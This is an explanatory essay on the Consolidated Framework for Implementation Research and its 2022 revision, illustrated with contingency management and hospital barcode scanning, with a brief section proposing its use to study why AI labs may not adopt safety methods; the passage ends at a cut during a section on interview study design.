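# The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research as a diagnostic for the adoption of AI safety methods

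## Why proven methods go unused, and what the framework is for

The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) is a list of defined factors that can help or hinder an organization in putting a new practice to use. Researchers in the US Veterans Affairs health system and at the University of Michigan published it in 2009, and a team from the same health system revised it in 2022. It belongs to implementation science, the study of how practices backed by good evidence become part of everyday work or fail to. Users have applied it mostly to health care, but effective safety methods may also go largely unused at companies that build AI.

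### A treatment that few clinics took up

Some patients who take methadone or buprenorphine for opioid addiction also use stimulants such as cocaine or methamphetamine. The opioid medication does not specifically reduce their stimulant use, and no drug has yet proved effective against stimulant addiction. A behavioral treatment called contingency management does work. Patients take drug tests and get a reward, often a voucher for goods or services, when a test indicates no recent use. *Implementing contingency management for stimulant use in opioid treatment programs*, the plan for a trial in opioid treatment clinics, ranks it among the most effective treatments for stimulant use, and possibly the most effective. But the plan also cites surveys in which as few as 10% of front-line addiction providers used contingency management, while more reported confronting their patients.

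The 10% is a low-end figure based on providers' self-reports, so the true share may well be higher. Low use is also not inherent to the treatment, since the Veterans Affairs system decided to roll it out to more than 100 outpatient programs. Elsewhere the obstacles were fairly ordinary. *A Smartphone-Smartcard Platform for Implementing Contingency Management in Buprenorphine Maintenance Patients* lists a lack of training, time, infrastructure and stable funding. A systematic review, *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*, treats money as the main obstacle. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, was reluctant to let Medicaid funds pay for the treatment because it feared fraud. The review reports no federal law against such spending and no case of Medicaid fraud linked to the treatment. *The path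 forward for substance use disorder treatment using contingency management* notes that California and Michigan now have programs called Recovery Incentives.

An ordinary trial of the treatment would reveal none of this. *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback* (Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers control many of the contextual factors in a randomized trial. If a research grant pays for the vouchers and a research assistant runs the drug tests, funding and staff time are no longer obstacles when enrollment begins. If the trial also compares patients who get vouchers with patients in the same clinics who don't, whatever the clinic contributes affects both groups alike and drops out of the comparison. The trial then gives a sound estimate of what vouchers do for a patient who gets them, but no information about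 a clinic that never offered them.

More trials of that kind would not necessarily have helped. In *Detailed Rationale for Constructs*, a supplement to the paper that introduced CFIR, Damschroder, Aron and colleagues conclude from earlier research that strong evidence matters for adoption but is never enough on its own.

### The basic terms

The **innovation** is what an organization puts into use. Here it is contingency management itself, which consists of the drug test, the reward and the rule that connects them. CFIR follows Everett Rogers, whose theory of how new practices spread counts any idea, practice or object as an innovation if the people adopting it see it as new, even if it is not new to the world.

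The patients are the **recipients**, the people the innovation is meant to benefit. The counselors who run the tests and hand out the vouchers are the **deliverers**. A clinic director who decides whether to offer the treatment is a key decision-maker. The clinic is the inner setting, and everything around it, including Medicaid, is the outer setting.

A **determinant** is a factor that hinders implementation (a barrier) or helps it (a facilitator). Medicaid's reluctance was a barrier, and a director who badly wanted the treatment would be a facilitator. CFIR is one of several **determinant frameworks**, which are lists of named and defined determinants that let two research teams record the same obstacle under the same name.

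An **implementation strategy** is an activity meant to get the innovation into use. For example, *Project MIMIC (Maximizing Implementation of Motivational Incentives in Clinics)*, a trial plan that draws on another framework, randomly assigns 30 opioid treatment programs to one of two packages of strategies (28 took part, according to *Using the IFASIS (Inventory of Factors Affecting Successful Implementation and Sustainment)*). Staff in both groups get training, performance feedback and continuing consultation. The second group also gets help with keeping the treatment going and Pay-for-Performance, which ties money for staff to their delivery of the treatment. Because the trial randomizes clinics rather than patients, it can detect differences in uptake that an ordinary trial would miss.

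### Why the innovation and the strategy must stay apart

The treatment and one of the strategies in MIMIC both involve paying people, so they are easy to confuse. Damschroder and colleagues separate the two by time, since the innovation continues after implementation is complete and the strategies end. Vouchers for patients are part of the treatment and have to continue for as long as the clinic offers it. Bonuses for staff are a strategy to get the treatment going, so they end once it is in place.

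Suppose a clinic sends its counselors to a workshop on contingency management, and six months later hardly any patient has received a voucher. The procedure may have too many steps for a busy counselor, in which case the clinic needs a simpler one, such as the smartphone platform, which runs the treatment automatically. Or the workshop may have been poor, in which case the clinic needs better training and can leave the treatment as it is. An evaluator who records "the contingency management program, including training" as a single item can't tell which remedy the clinic needs. *The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) User Guide* (Reardon, Damschroder and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument in general terms and tells users to define the boundary between a method and the work of implementing it when they design a study.

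MIMIC's design addresses the problem. Both groups of clinics deliver the same treatment, so any difference in uptake beyond chance should come from the two additions that only the second group receives. Because those clinics get both, the comparison is less informative about which addition caused the difference.

Whether something counts as the innovation or as a strategy depends on the project. If a health department wants its clinics to adopt a coaching scheme, then coaching, normally a strategy, becomes the innovation. Reardon and colleagues allow this but warn that defining the terms takes extra effort.

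### How the 2009 version came about

Researchers already had many implementation theories before CFIR. In 2009, Damschroder, Aron and colleagues observed in *Fostering implementation of health services research findings into practice* that these theories overlapped heavily, that each left out important factors found in others, and that their terms and definitions did not match. For example, one review had found 54 definitions of organizational climate. A team that picked one theory therefore had no guidance on the factors it left out, and had trouble comparing its results with those of a team that had picked another.

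Damschroder and colleagues started from a synthesis by Trisha Greenhalgh and others, which drew on nearly 500 sources in 13 fields of research. From there they followed citations and suggestions from colleagues, mostly keeping to theories that themselves rested on a literature synthesis or a large study. They did not claim an exhaustive search. They did report that the last seven models they reviewed added no new factor. Their published list has 19 models, Greenhalgh's plus 18 others. (The supplement speaks of 17 others, apparently a slip, since it also refers to "the 19 models".)

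They then mapped the factors in these models onto one list, merging labels that covered much the same thing. For example, some models listed observability (whether people can see a practice's benefits) separately from relative advantage (whether people think the practice is better than the alternative). The team included observability under relative advantage because the two would be hard to measure separately. They split other concepts, for instance separating an organization's lasting culture from the more changeable climate of a team or unit. They included a factor only if it was supported by the literature, consistently defined, in line with their own experience and potentially measurable.

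The resulting framework is usually described as having 39 constructs, which is CFIR's word for named and defined determinants. They fall into five domains: the intervention (the 2009 word for the innovation), the outer setting, the inner setting, the individuals involved and the process of implementation. The domain counts in the paper's abstract add up to 37. The total reaches 39 only if two group headings, Implementation Climate and Readiness for Implementation, are included. The current version has 48 constructs and 19 subconstructs, still in five domains.

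A factor is on the list because theorists and the CFIR team thought it important, which is weaker than evidence that changing the factor changes the result. The 19 theories also did not agree very closely. Available resources appear in 10 of them, and the cost of the intervention in only five. Damschroder and colleagues left open how the constructs act on one another, and offered the framework as a base on which others could build and test theories. If a clinic lacks money and its director is indifferent, CFIR has names for both problems, but it would take a study to find out which of them is holding the treatment back, or whether the director would care more if the money were there.

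Anyone using the framework also has to ask the people in the clinic. Most of the constructs concern perceptions because, as the 2009 paper explains, an outside panel may rate the evidence for a practice as excellent while the staff see the same evidence quite differently, and the staff's view is the one that affects implementation.

### Two kinds of outcome

Several users of the 2009 version asked for it to specify the outcomes that its listed causes are meant to explain. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022) responded with the Outcomes Addendum, published as *Conceptualizing outcomes for use with the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR)*. The addendum mainly distinguishes implementation outcomes, such as whether the clinic adopts and delivers contingency management, from innovation outcomes, such as whether the treatment, once delivered, benefits patients, counselors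 or directors.

An effective treatment can fail because a clinic implements it poorly. Contingency management, for example, depends on an *immediate* reward. If a clinic hands out its vouchers three weeks late and the patients go on using cocaine, an evaluator who looks only at the drug tests will conclude that the treatment doesn't work. The addendum calls this a "Type III" error, an existing term for blaming the innovation for the effects of poor implementation. A clinic can also deliver a useless treatment perfectly. MIMIC's plan separates implementation outcomes, its primary aim, from patient outcomes, a secondary one.

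The addendum also separates anticipated outcomes, which are forecasts, from actual ones. It has a pair of terms for each stage:

| Question for the clinic | Anticipated outcome | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Do the director and the counselors decide to offer the treatment? | Adoptability | Adoption |
| Do the counselors deliver it? | Implementability | Implementation |
| Do they keep delivering it over the long term? | Sustainability | Sustainment |

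Researchers use the determinants to predict an outcome before implementation and to explain it afterwards. If a counselor who has not yet given out any vouchers says in an interview that she would happily do so, her answer is evidence about implementability. The addendum likewise treats acceptability and feasibility as earlier assessments that may predict an outcome, although another well-known framework counts them as outcomes. Forecasts can also affect what happens, because expectations attract or discourage investment. For example, a director who expects the treatment to fail may never pay for the test kits.

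The last row of the table again connects the two kinds of outcome. A treatment that helps patients but wears out the clinicians, or costs the clinic too much, is unlikely to last. MIMIC's schedule partly allows for this, with five months of preparation, ten of implementation and six in which the researchers monitor whether the treatment continues (*Proceedings of the 15th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, 2023).

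### What CFIR leaves to other tools

CFIR covers how determinants affect implementation outcomes. Reardon and colleagues recommend a development framework for designing an innovation and a process model for the sequence of steps to introduce one. CFIR does have a domain for the implementation process, but it is meant for recording how well people carried out activities such as planning and engaging others, not for instructing them in how to do so.

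Benefit to recipients is also outside CFIR's scope. To learn why vouchers help one patient and not another, a researcher would need data on the patients and a theory of the treatment. More than 20 users wanted CFIR to include data collected directly from recipients, but Damschroder and colleagues rejected this except when recipients also help to implement or deliver the innovation. Their reason is that patients rarely have much say in what a clinic implements, which the researchers regret and hope will change.

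CFIR can help explain why an organization does not use a method, but it cannot show that the organization should use it. This limit matters a good deal when the evidence is in dispute. According to the addendum, an innovation should ideally have strong evidence behind it before anyone implements it, though researchers disagree about what kinds of evidence are enough. That disagreement hardly matters for contingency management, which has been thoroughly tested, but low uptake of a less tested method might simply reflect good judgment.

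### The question about AI labs

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can choose from a growing literature of safety methods, which are techniques and procedures meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm. The people who train and ship models may still not use a method that works in a paper. The reason might be the cost, a launch date, the lack of anyone whose job it was, or a reasonable doubt that the method would work on a production model. Each reason would call for a different response, but the paper's experiments can't show which one applies, just as a trial of vouchers can't explain why a clinic never offered any. Reardon and colleagues say that researchers can adapt CFIR to any innovation, but their own examples of an inner setting are a hospital, a school and a city. Treating a frontier lab as an inner setting is a proposal,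 and a list drawn up mainly from health care research may not have the right entries for it.

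## The five domains, their constructs and the 2022 revision

Seven of CFIR's 48 constructs have subconstructs, 19 in total. Damschroder and colleagues published the definitions in October 2022. The definitions of the nine roles name groups of people. Every other definition completes the phrase "the degree to which", as in the degree to which an innovation has robust evidence behind it, so an organization can have more or less of a construct.

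| Domain | Constructs (subconstructs in parentheses) | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Source; Evidence Base; Relative Advantage; Adaptability; Trialability; Complexity; Design; Cost | 8 |
| Outer Setting | Critical Incidents; Local Attitudes; Local Conditions; Partnerships & Connections; Policies & Laws; Financing; External Pressure (Societal Pressure, Market Pressure, Performance Measurement Pressure) | 7 (3) |
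| Inner Setting: lasting features | Structural Characteristics (Physical Infrastructure, Information Technology Infrastructure, Work Infrastructure); Relational Connections; Communications; Culture (Human Equality-Centeredness, Recipient-Centeredness, Deliverer-Centeredness, Learning-Centeredness) | 4 (7) |
| Inner Setting: specific to one innovation | Tension for Change; Compatibility; Relative Priority; Incentive Systems; Mission Alignment; Available Resources (Funding, Space, Materials & Equipment); Access to Knowledge & Information | 7 (3) |
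| Individuals: roles | High-level Leaders; Mid-level Leaders; Opinion Leaders; Implementation Facilitators; Implementation Leads; Implementation Team Members; Other Implementation Support; Innovation Deliverers; Innovation Recipients | 9 |
| Individuals: characteristics | Need; Capability; Opportunity; Motivation | 4 |
| Implementation Process | Teaming; Assessing Needs (Innovation Deliverers, Innovation Recipients); Assessing Context; Planning; Tailoring Strategies; Engaging (Innovation Deliverers, Innovation Recipients); Doing; Reflecting & Evaluating (Implementation, Innovation); Adapting | 9 (6) |

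The full names in the first row all begin with the word Innovation, as in Innovation Cost.

For most constructs, a higher degree helps implementation. Innovation Complexity and Critical Incidents are exceptions, since a complicated innovation is harder to introduce and a disaster disrupts the work. Innovation Cost is defined as the degree to which the costs are *affordable*, so a cheap device scores high on it, and an analyst who relies on the name alone could easily record a facilitator as a barrier. *DRAFT CFIR 2.0 Constructs and Definitions*, a working version from February 2022, used "expensive" instead, which reversed the construct's direction.

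### Innovation

Suppose a hospital wants its nurses to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine before each dose, so that a computer can catch mismatches. The scanning is the innovation, the nurses are the deliverers and the patients are the recipients.

The constructs in the Innovation domain describe the scanning system itself. Innovation Source is the credibility of whoever developed or publicly backed it. Nurses may trust a system from a respected teaching hospital more than the same system from a salesman. Evidence Base is the strength of the evidence that scanning works, and Relative Advantage is whether scanning is better than current practice or the available alternatives. Strong evidence doesn't guarantee an advantage, because a trial may show that scanning prevents more errors than no check, while this hospital already has a second nurse check every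 dose.

Complexity depends on the innovation's scope and on how many steps and connections it has. Scanning adds two steps to each dose and needs a link between the pharmacy's records and the ward's. Design is how well made and packaged the innovation is, so a scanner with a sticky trigger does badly on Design even if the procedure is simple. Cost includes the purchase price and running costs. Trialability is whether the hospital can try the innovation on a small scale and then undo it. A trial is easy if one ward can borrow a few scanners, but harder if the pharmacy must first relabel its entire stock.

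Adaptability is how far people can change the innovation to suit local needs. In 2009, Damschroder and colleagues explained it by dividing an innovation into a core, which has to stay as it is, and an "adaptable periphery". Their example was a computer reminder to screen patients for obesity. The core includes showing the alert at the right time for the right patient. Each clinic can decide, based on how it works, whether the alert appears while a nurse or the doctor assesses the patient.

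Adaptability is easy to confuse with Compatibility, an Inner Setting construct that describes how well the innovation fits the organization's workflows, systems and processes. If the obesity reminder appears on the doctor's screen in a hospital where nurses do the weighing, Compatibility is low. If the hospital can move the reminder to the nurse's screen, Adaptability is high, and the poor fit matters far less. Someone still has to make the change, which CFIR records under Adapting, in the Implementation Process domain.

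### Outer Setting

Researchers have to decide where the organization under study ends and its Outer Setting begins. In the 2009 paper, outlying clinics could belong to the Outer Setting in one study and to the Inner Setting in another. The 2022 version also allows several levels within either setting. One team that Damschroder and colleagues cite worked with three nested levels: the pilot clinics, their peer clinics and the larger health system.

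Partnerships & Connections covers the hospital's ties to outside bodies such as referral networks, universities and professional associations. Policies & Laws covers legislation, regulations, professional guidelines and accreditation standards. Financing covers outside funding, such as a grant or an insurer's reimbursement.

Local Attitudes are the values and beliefs that affect whether the surrounding community supports the innovation, including beliefs about whether the innovation's recipients deserve help. Local Conditions are the economic, environmental, political and technological circumstances. These two constructs matter little for barcode scanners but more for something like Housing First, an approach to homelessness that needs support from community bodies outside the health service. Critical Incidents are large or unexpected events that disrupt the work, such as a pandemic.

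External Pressure has three subconstructs. For the scanning project, Societal Pressure could be a newspaper campaign after a fatal overdose. Market Pressure could be a rival hospital advertising that it already scans every dose. Performance Measurement Pressure could be a public table of medication errors by hospital.

Tension for Change is separate from External Pressure. It belongs to the Inner Setting and means that the current situation is intolerable and needs to change. A hospital has Tension for Change if its nurses have had so many near misses that they can't stand the present system. If the newspaper campaign is the only reason anyone is discussing scanners, the hospital has External Pressure. A hospital can have strong External Pressure without Tension for Change, for example when the ward staff think the published error table is wrong and see nothing to fix. An evaluator who merged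 the two constructs would probably overestimate how willingly those staff will scan.

### Inner Setting

The inner setting domain has 21 constructs and subconstructs, more than any other domain. Damschroder and colleagues divide its constructs into two groups. Four describe lasting features of the organization, which a hospital would have whether or not it adopted barcode scanning. The other seven exist only in relation to a particular innovation.

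Among the lasting features, Structural Characteristics is how well the infrastructure helps the place function. It covers Physical Infrastructure, which is the building's layout and other tangible features; Information Technology Infrastructure, which is the systems for communication, records and data; and Work Infrastructure, which is the division of tasks and the general staffing level. Relational Connections is the quality of relationships, networks and teams, including those that cross departmental or professional boundaries. Communications is the quality of information sharing across the same boundaries. The two can differ, since a pharmacist and a head nurse may get on well but have no regular way to tell each other that a batch of labels won't scan.

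Culture means shared values, beliefs and norms. Its subconstructs are Human Equality-Centeredness (the equal worth of all people), Recipient-Centeredness (care for the welfare of patients), Deliverer-Centeredness (care for the welfare of staff) and Learning-Centeredness (routinely improving, learning from data and feeling safe to speak up). A hospital can do well on one and badly on another, as many do when they care a great deal about patients but wear out their nurses.

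Seven constructs concern a specific innovation: Tension for Change, Compatibility, Mission Alignment, Access to Knowledge & Information, Available Resources, Relative Priority, and Incentive Systems. Mission Alignment is whether the innovation is in line with the organization's overall purpose. Access to Knowledge & Information is whether staff can get guidance and training. Available Resources divides into Funding, Space, and Materials & Equipment. Relative Priority and Incentive Systems closely resemble constructs in other domains.

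Relative Priority is how important the innovation is compared with the organization's other initiatives, while Relative Advantage compares it with other ways of doing the same job. The nurses may all agree that scanning beats the paper check (high Relative Advantage) in a year when the hospital is opening a new wing and has put every other project on hold (low Relative Priority). More evidence about scanning would not help, because nobody doubts that it works. High Mission Alignment would not help much either, because although preventing overdoses fits the hospital's mission very well, the new wing fits it too.

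Incentive Systems, Financing, Funding and Innovation Cost can all involve money. An insurer that reimburses the hospital for each scanned dose provides Financing. If the hospital counts scanning in its nurses' performance reviews, that is part of its Incentive Systems, which also include punishments and intangible rewards. Funding is whether money for the project is available inside the hospital. Financing does not guarantee Funding, because the finance office may spend the insurer's payments on something else. Innovation Cost is whether the hospital can afford the scanners. In the contingency management example, Medicaid's reluctance to pay for the treatment was a Financing barrier, and a clinic director could have done little about it with staff bonuses.

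The labels also depend on where researchers draw the boundary of the inner setting. A grant from the hospital's management counts as Funding if the inner setting is the whole hospital, but as Financing if it is a single ward, because the money then comes from outside. Two studies of the same hospital can therefore report different barriers even when they agree on the facts.

The division between lasting and specific constructs affects what a comparison can show. Suppose the hospital adopted barcode scanning quickly but has ignored a hand-washing protocol for years. Its Culture and Communications were the same for both, so they can't explain the difference on their own. The explanation has to involve something that differed, such as Relative Priority or the design of the protocol, although a lasting feature may have made that difference matter more. A study of one innovation in 20 hospitals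 can't narrow the explanation this way, because everything in the domain can vary between hospitals. The team calls the lasting features persistent general characteristics, but they can change. A hospital that loses a third of its nurses has a different Work Infrastructure by the end of the year.

### Individuals

The Individuals domain separates people's roles in the project from their characteristics. High-level Leaders have a high level of authority, such as the hospital's director. Mid-level Leaders report to them and supervise others. Opinion Leaders have informal influence, such as a veteran nurse whose opinion of the scanners matters to the other staff. Implementation Leads direct the effort to put the innovation into use, and Implementation Team Members work with them, ideally including some deliverers and recipients. Other Implementation Support covers anyone else who helps. In the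 hospital, the nurses are the Innovation Deliverers and the patients are the Innovation Recipients.

An Implementation Facilitator is a person with subject expertise who coaches or assists, such as a trainer from the scanner company. The name is confusing because elsewhere in CFIR a facilitator is any determinant that helps implementation, and an incompetent Implementation Facilitator is a barrier.

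One person may have several roles. In a small hospital, the head nurse might lead the project, supervise the ward and scan medicines herself. *DRAFT CFIR 2.0 Constructs and Definitions* recommends that analysts sort statements by role and by whether the person works inside or outside the organization before recording the person's characteristics. The order matters because the head nurse may have plenty of authority as a supervisor but no time to lead the project.

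There are four characteristics. Capability is whether people have the knowledge and skills for their role. It differs from Access to Knowledge & Information, since a hospital can offer excellent training to a nurse who still can't work the scanner. Opportunity is whether people have the availability, scope and power to do what the role requires. Motivation is whether they are committed to it. Need is a deficit in survival, well-being or personal fulfillment that the innovation will address. Patients at risk of an overdose have an obvious Need, but staff can have one too, such as a nurse who loses sleep over a near miss.

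### Implementation Process

The constructs in the last domain cover how far people carried out the activities meant to get the innovation into use. Teaming is coordinating on interdependent tasks. Assessing Needs is finding out what deliverers and recipients need and prefer, and Assessing Context is looking for barriers and facilitators. Planning is settling roles, steps, goals and measures in advance. Tailoring Strategies is choosing activities that fit the barriers found. Engaging is encouraging people to take part and, like Assessing Needs, has separate entries for deliverers and recipients. Doing is introducing the innovation in small steps or trial cycles. Reflecting & Evaluating is collecting and discussing information about success, with separate subconstructs for the implementation and the innovation. Adapting is changing the innovation or the organization so that they fit each other.

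Some of these constructs have a counterpart elsewhere in the list that describes what is possible. The hospital could try scanning on one ward (Trialability) but may switch every ward over on the same day (low Doing). It may have a culture of caring for patients (Recipient-Centeredness) but never ask them whether they mind being woken at night to have a wristband scanned (low Assessing Needs).

Some users of the 2009 version objected that this domain seemed to list strategies, when a determinant framework should list circumstances. In their slides *Introducing CFIR 2.0 Updates*, Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues quote a user who found it the hardest domain to code because it seemed to intersect with all the others. The team kept it on the ground that the quality of an activity can itself be a determinant. For example, Planning is a barrier if the planning meeting took place but nobody agreed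 who would replace the scanners' batteries. The domain includes only a few best practices. The team judged that including all 73 implementation strategies from a separate compilation, Expert Recommendations for Implementing Change, was outside CFIR's scope.

### How the team revised the list

The team searched two databases for articles published between 2009 and July 6, 2020 that mentioned CFIR in the title or abstract, and found 376. Two reviewers read 40 of them and compared what they had extracted, then one of them read the rest. Only 59 articles (16%) contained any feedback on the framework. In August 2020 the team sent a survey to the 334 corresponding authors it could reach; 157 responded and 134 (40%) completed it. Three team members then independently wrote a recommendation on every piece of feedback, and met for about three hours a week from September 2020 to February 2022 to agree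 on the changes.

This process collected complaints thoroughly, but nobody tested whether the new constructs predict success better than the old ones. The team called for more work on how constructs relate to one another and to outcomes. Two of the three people who decided on the changes had also helped develop the 2009 version. They knew the framework extremely well, but a newcomer might have been more willing to discard parts of it.

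Everyone in the survey had published work that used or discussed CFIR, about two-thirds had used it in more than one project, and 83% had used it in health care. The team chose experienced users because they know its problems first-hand. But a researcher who tried CFIR, found it hopeless and switched to another framework would not be in the sample, so the survey probably understates how hard CFIR is for people in general.

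### What users thought of the 2009 version

| Statement about the 2009 version | Yes | Partially | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More complicated than necessary | 16% | 43% | 39% | 2% |
| Easy for implementation researchers to use | 50% | 45% | 2% | 3% |
| Easy for "non-implementation researchers" to use | 16% | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| Organized in a logical way | 57% | 39% | 2% | 1% |
| Applicable across different settings | 67% | 15% | 2% | 16% |
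| Useful for designing implementation strategies | 65% | 26% | 3% | 6% |
| Useful for reporting determinants | 77% | 17% | 1% | 6% |

Damschroder and colleagues report that 58% of respondents found CFIR more complicated than necessary. That figure combines the 16% who answered "yes" and the 43% who answered "partially" (the two add up to 59% only because of rounding). More than twice as many respondents disagreed outright as agreed outright.

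The team also reports that only 16% found CFIR easy for non-researchers to use, counting only the "yes" answers. Counting "partially" as well, as the previous figure does, would raise the share to 52%. The two figures follow different rules, but both count "partially" against the framework. The chart in the slides has only "yes" and "no" bars and shows 84% "no" for ease of use by non-researchers, although just 29% of respondents chose that answer.

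The 16% figure is also uncertain because the respondents were researchers guessing about other people, and almost a fifth of them said they didn't know. The item's phrase "non-implementation researchers" could also mean researchers from other fields, a different group from hospital managers. It seems that few experienced users were confident that outsiders could manage CFIR alone.

Users applied the framework mostly to research. Over 80% had used it to collect, analyze or interpret data. Almost two-thirds called it useful for designing implementation strategies, but only 32% had used it for that.

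### What changed and why

Many of the edits concern language. The 2009 version used the terms "interventions" and "patients", which made little sense to users in schools or farming, so the revision uses "innovations", "recipients" and "deliverers". The team also replaced the word "stakeholders" with a description of people with influence or power over the outcome of implementation. Some old labels puzzled people, so Cosmopolitanism became Partnerships & Connections and Peer Pressure became Market Pressure.

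Other changes split constructs that contained more than one idea. Users called External Policies and Incentives very broad. A law that required barcode scanning, a grant to pay for it and a public ranking of error rates would all have fallen under it, although a hospital would respond differently to each. The revision has separate constructs for laws, financing and the various kinds of pressure. Networks and Communications, which a user had described as double-barreled, was likewise split into Relational Connections and Communications.

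Culture had become a catch-all construct, which one respondent called "my 'I don't know where else this fits' bucket". Others pointed out that the framework did not address racism or sexism in care. The researchers added four subconstructs to Culture in response to both complaints, but they admitted that they lacked expertise in equity and urged users to combine CFIR with theories from people who have it.

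The original framework placed patients in the outer setting, leaders in the inner setting, and champions and project leaders in the process domain. To classify a statement about a head nurse, an analyst therefore had to decide which role she was playing at the time before choosing a domain. The 2022 revision puts all roles in the Individuals domain. It also merges the champion with the formally appointed leader because users couldn't reliably tell them apart.

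The team replaced all the old individual traits. One of them, Knowledge and Beliefs about the innovation, overlapped with the whole Innovation domain. If a nurse said that scanning was no safer than paper, the analyst could file the remark as her belief or as a point against the innovation. Three of the new constructs, Capability, Opportunity and Motivation, come from COM-B, a model of behavior that draws on a consensus among behavioral theorists and on a principle of criminal law about what makes an act voluntary. The model explains behavior in general, so it applies to a director as well as to a nurse. Projects that need more detail can use the larger Theoretical Domains Framework, which has 84 constructs from theories of behavior change and links to each part of COM-B. The team added Need on its own initiative, partly to keep something of the old construct Patient Needs and Resources.

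The 2022 revision no longer counts Implementation Climate and Readiness for Implementation, the two group headings of the 2009 version, as determinants. Roughly, climate was whether staff were receptive and could expect support and rewards for using the innovation, and readiness was whether the organization was prepared to go ahead. Researchers broadly agree that both result from several determinants, but not on which ones. Damschroder and colleagues therefore classed them, with acceptability and feasibility, as antecedent assessments in the Outcomes Addendum.

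The change also helps prevent double counting. A hospital with no money for scanners is unready because it has no money. If the list includes both Readiness and Available Resources, an analyst may count this one problem twice and then report that unreadiness prevented implementation, without identifying what the hospital needs to fix.

A few additions came from outside the survey. The team added Critical Incidents after the literature search ended in July 2020, to cover events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. The team also compared the result with Nilsen and Bernhardsson's review of 17 determinant frameworks, which had identified 12 dimensions of context. The 2009 version covered all of these except dedicated time and the physical environment, which Opportunity and Physical Infrastructure now cover.

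### A longer list for users who wanted a simpler one

Users often blamed the number of constructs for CFIR's complexity. But when the survey asked for specific changes, 42% of those who answered recommended additions and only 28% recommended removals. Nearly everyone who responded suggested a revision or addition. The team had to choose between shortening the list and adding to it, and the revised list is longer.

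The usual count of 39 constructs for the 2009 version includes subconstructs, so it should be compared with the 67 constructs and subconstructs in the current version. That is an increase of about 70%. The Outer Setting grew from 4 entries to 10, and Implementation Process grew from 8 to 15 even though several roles were moved out of it. Individuals grew from 5 to 13, mostly because roles were moved into it. Only the Innovation domain stayed the same size, with eight entries.

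Adding entries to the framework does not necessarily make it harder to use. If Culture is a single construct, analysts have to draw their own distinctions within it, and two analysts will probably draw different ones. Four defined subconstructs make that job easier. One respondent also thought that CFIR is blamed for a difficulty that belongs to implementation research itself. That is surely partly right, since a study of a hospital has to deal with budgets, rivalries, old computers and tired nurses. Researchers can also use only the constructs that suit their project.

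But each split also creates a new boundary for analysts to get wrong. For example, analysts who no longer have to wonder what External Policies and Incentives includes must now distinguish Financing from Funding. Many survey respondents had asked for help distinguishing neighboring constructs. The team said it could not provide this in the 2022 paper and promised a practical guide.

In their 2025 guide, Reardon and colleagues report that the revision had brought hundreds of requests for further guidance, and that they had seen potential and actual misuse of CFIR in grant applications and published papers. This doesn't prove that the revision made matters worse, because CFIR had more than 10,000 citations by then, and a popular framework will attract questions and mistakes whatever its quality. The survey ratings can't settle the matter either, because they all concern the 2009 version. Still,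 Reardon and colleagues advise any project that uses CFIR to have a methodologist or analyst with experience in implementation science or in the framework itself, which suggests that CFIR has not become simple enough for a hospital manager to use alone. The revision addressed the gaps in the list and many of its ambiguities, but it did little to meet the wish for simplicity.

### Perceptions or facts

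When an analyst records funding for the scanners as a barrier, the entry may mean that the hospital has no money for them or that the staff believe it has none. Some survey respondents could not tell which of these the constructs were supposed to capture, and one added that both seem important.

The developers have changed how they refer to perception in the framework's definitions. In 2009, Damschroder, Aron and colleagues defined Relative Priority in *CFIR Constructs with Short Definitions* as a shared perception of how important the implementation is. The draft of February 2022 made perceptions the subject of all five domains. It allowed objective measures of the innovation's features but asserted that perceptions have more influence on the outcome. The slides also told researchers to ask for "perceptions of the degree to which" something is so. In its October 2022 paper, the team dropped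 "perceptions of" from the definitions and kept "the degree to which". The team wrote that answers will probably blend objective reality with subjective perception. For example, a hospital either has electronic records or does not, but how well those records support its work is partly a matter of opinion. The team added that a full answer would need an underlying theory of assessment, which the paper does not provide.

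Tension for Change consists in people finding the situation intolerable, and Culture consists of shared beliefs, so for these constructs there is little difference between what staff perceive and what is true. But if the wireless network does not reach the far end of the ward, the scanners will fail there whatever anyone believes. The draft's claim that perceptions matter more is plausible for a nurse's decision to pick up the scanner, but it can't be right about the network.

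The constructs in between, such as Evidence Base, Relative Advantage, Innovation Cost and Funding, are harder to interpret. Suppose the nurses consider scanning no safer than the paper check, but the hospital's own error records show that it is much safer. An analyst who records low Relative Advantage has reported the nurses' opinion correctly but is wrong about the scanner. If the nurses are mistaken, the hospital should show them the records, but if the scanner really is no better, it should stop buying it. An analyst can't tell from the construct's name alone which remedy the hospital needs.

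An evaluator can get around this by rating each source separately. The templates in the 2025 guide have room for separate ratings from interviews, surveys and observations, so an analyst could compare the nurses' opinion with the error records and treat a mismatch as a finding. That requires access to the records, though, and most studies depend heavily on what people say. The 2022 paper cites a review of 26 articles that made meaningful use of CFIR, of which ten used only qualitative methods and 13 combined them with quantitative ones. Questionnaires would not remove the difficulty, because the best-rated ones generally rely on staff's own ratings too.

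Hindsight makes this problem worse, and fifteen of those 26 articles applied CFIR after implementation, when the people involved already knew how things had turned out. A nurse who watched the scanning project collapse may well remember the director as less committed than he seemed at the time. Reardon and colleagues recommend that an outside evaluator supply an "objective" measure of implementation, such as administrative data. For scanning, the hospital's computer could count the doses that nurses scanned. This would keep the staff's mood from affecting the measure of success, but it wouldn't correct their memory of the director.

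## Interview studies of barriers and how they are run

Researchers most often use CFIR to study how the people implementing an innovation experienced the work. *A systematic review of the use of the Consolidated Framework* (Kirk, Kelley and colleagues, 2016) examined 26 articles, and this was the main aim of about 19 of them. Researchers usually interview those people, sort their answers under CFIR's constructs, and judge how much each construct helped or hindered implementation.

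Reardon and colleagues divide such a study into five steps: design, data collection, analysis, interpretation and dissemination. They drew on their experience with more than 50 projects, mostly in US health care, and agreed on the text over a year of discussions. The steps are therefore advice from experts in the framework, which is weaker support than an experiment would give.

### Designing the study

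Researchers first choose a question and an implementation outcome. The outcome is a forecast before the launch and an actual result afterwards, and some projects look at both. Without an outcome, researchers can collect complaints but can't tell which ones are associated with poor results.

Next they define the boundaries between the five domains for their project. For example, the link between the pharmacy's records and the ward's could belong to the scanning system or to the hospital's general computer network. If the team doesn't decide which, one analyst may file a crash under Innovation Design and another under Information Technology Infrastructure.

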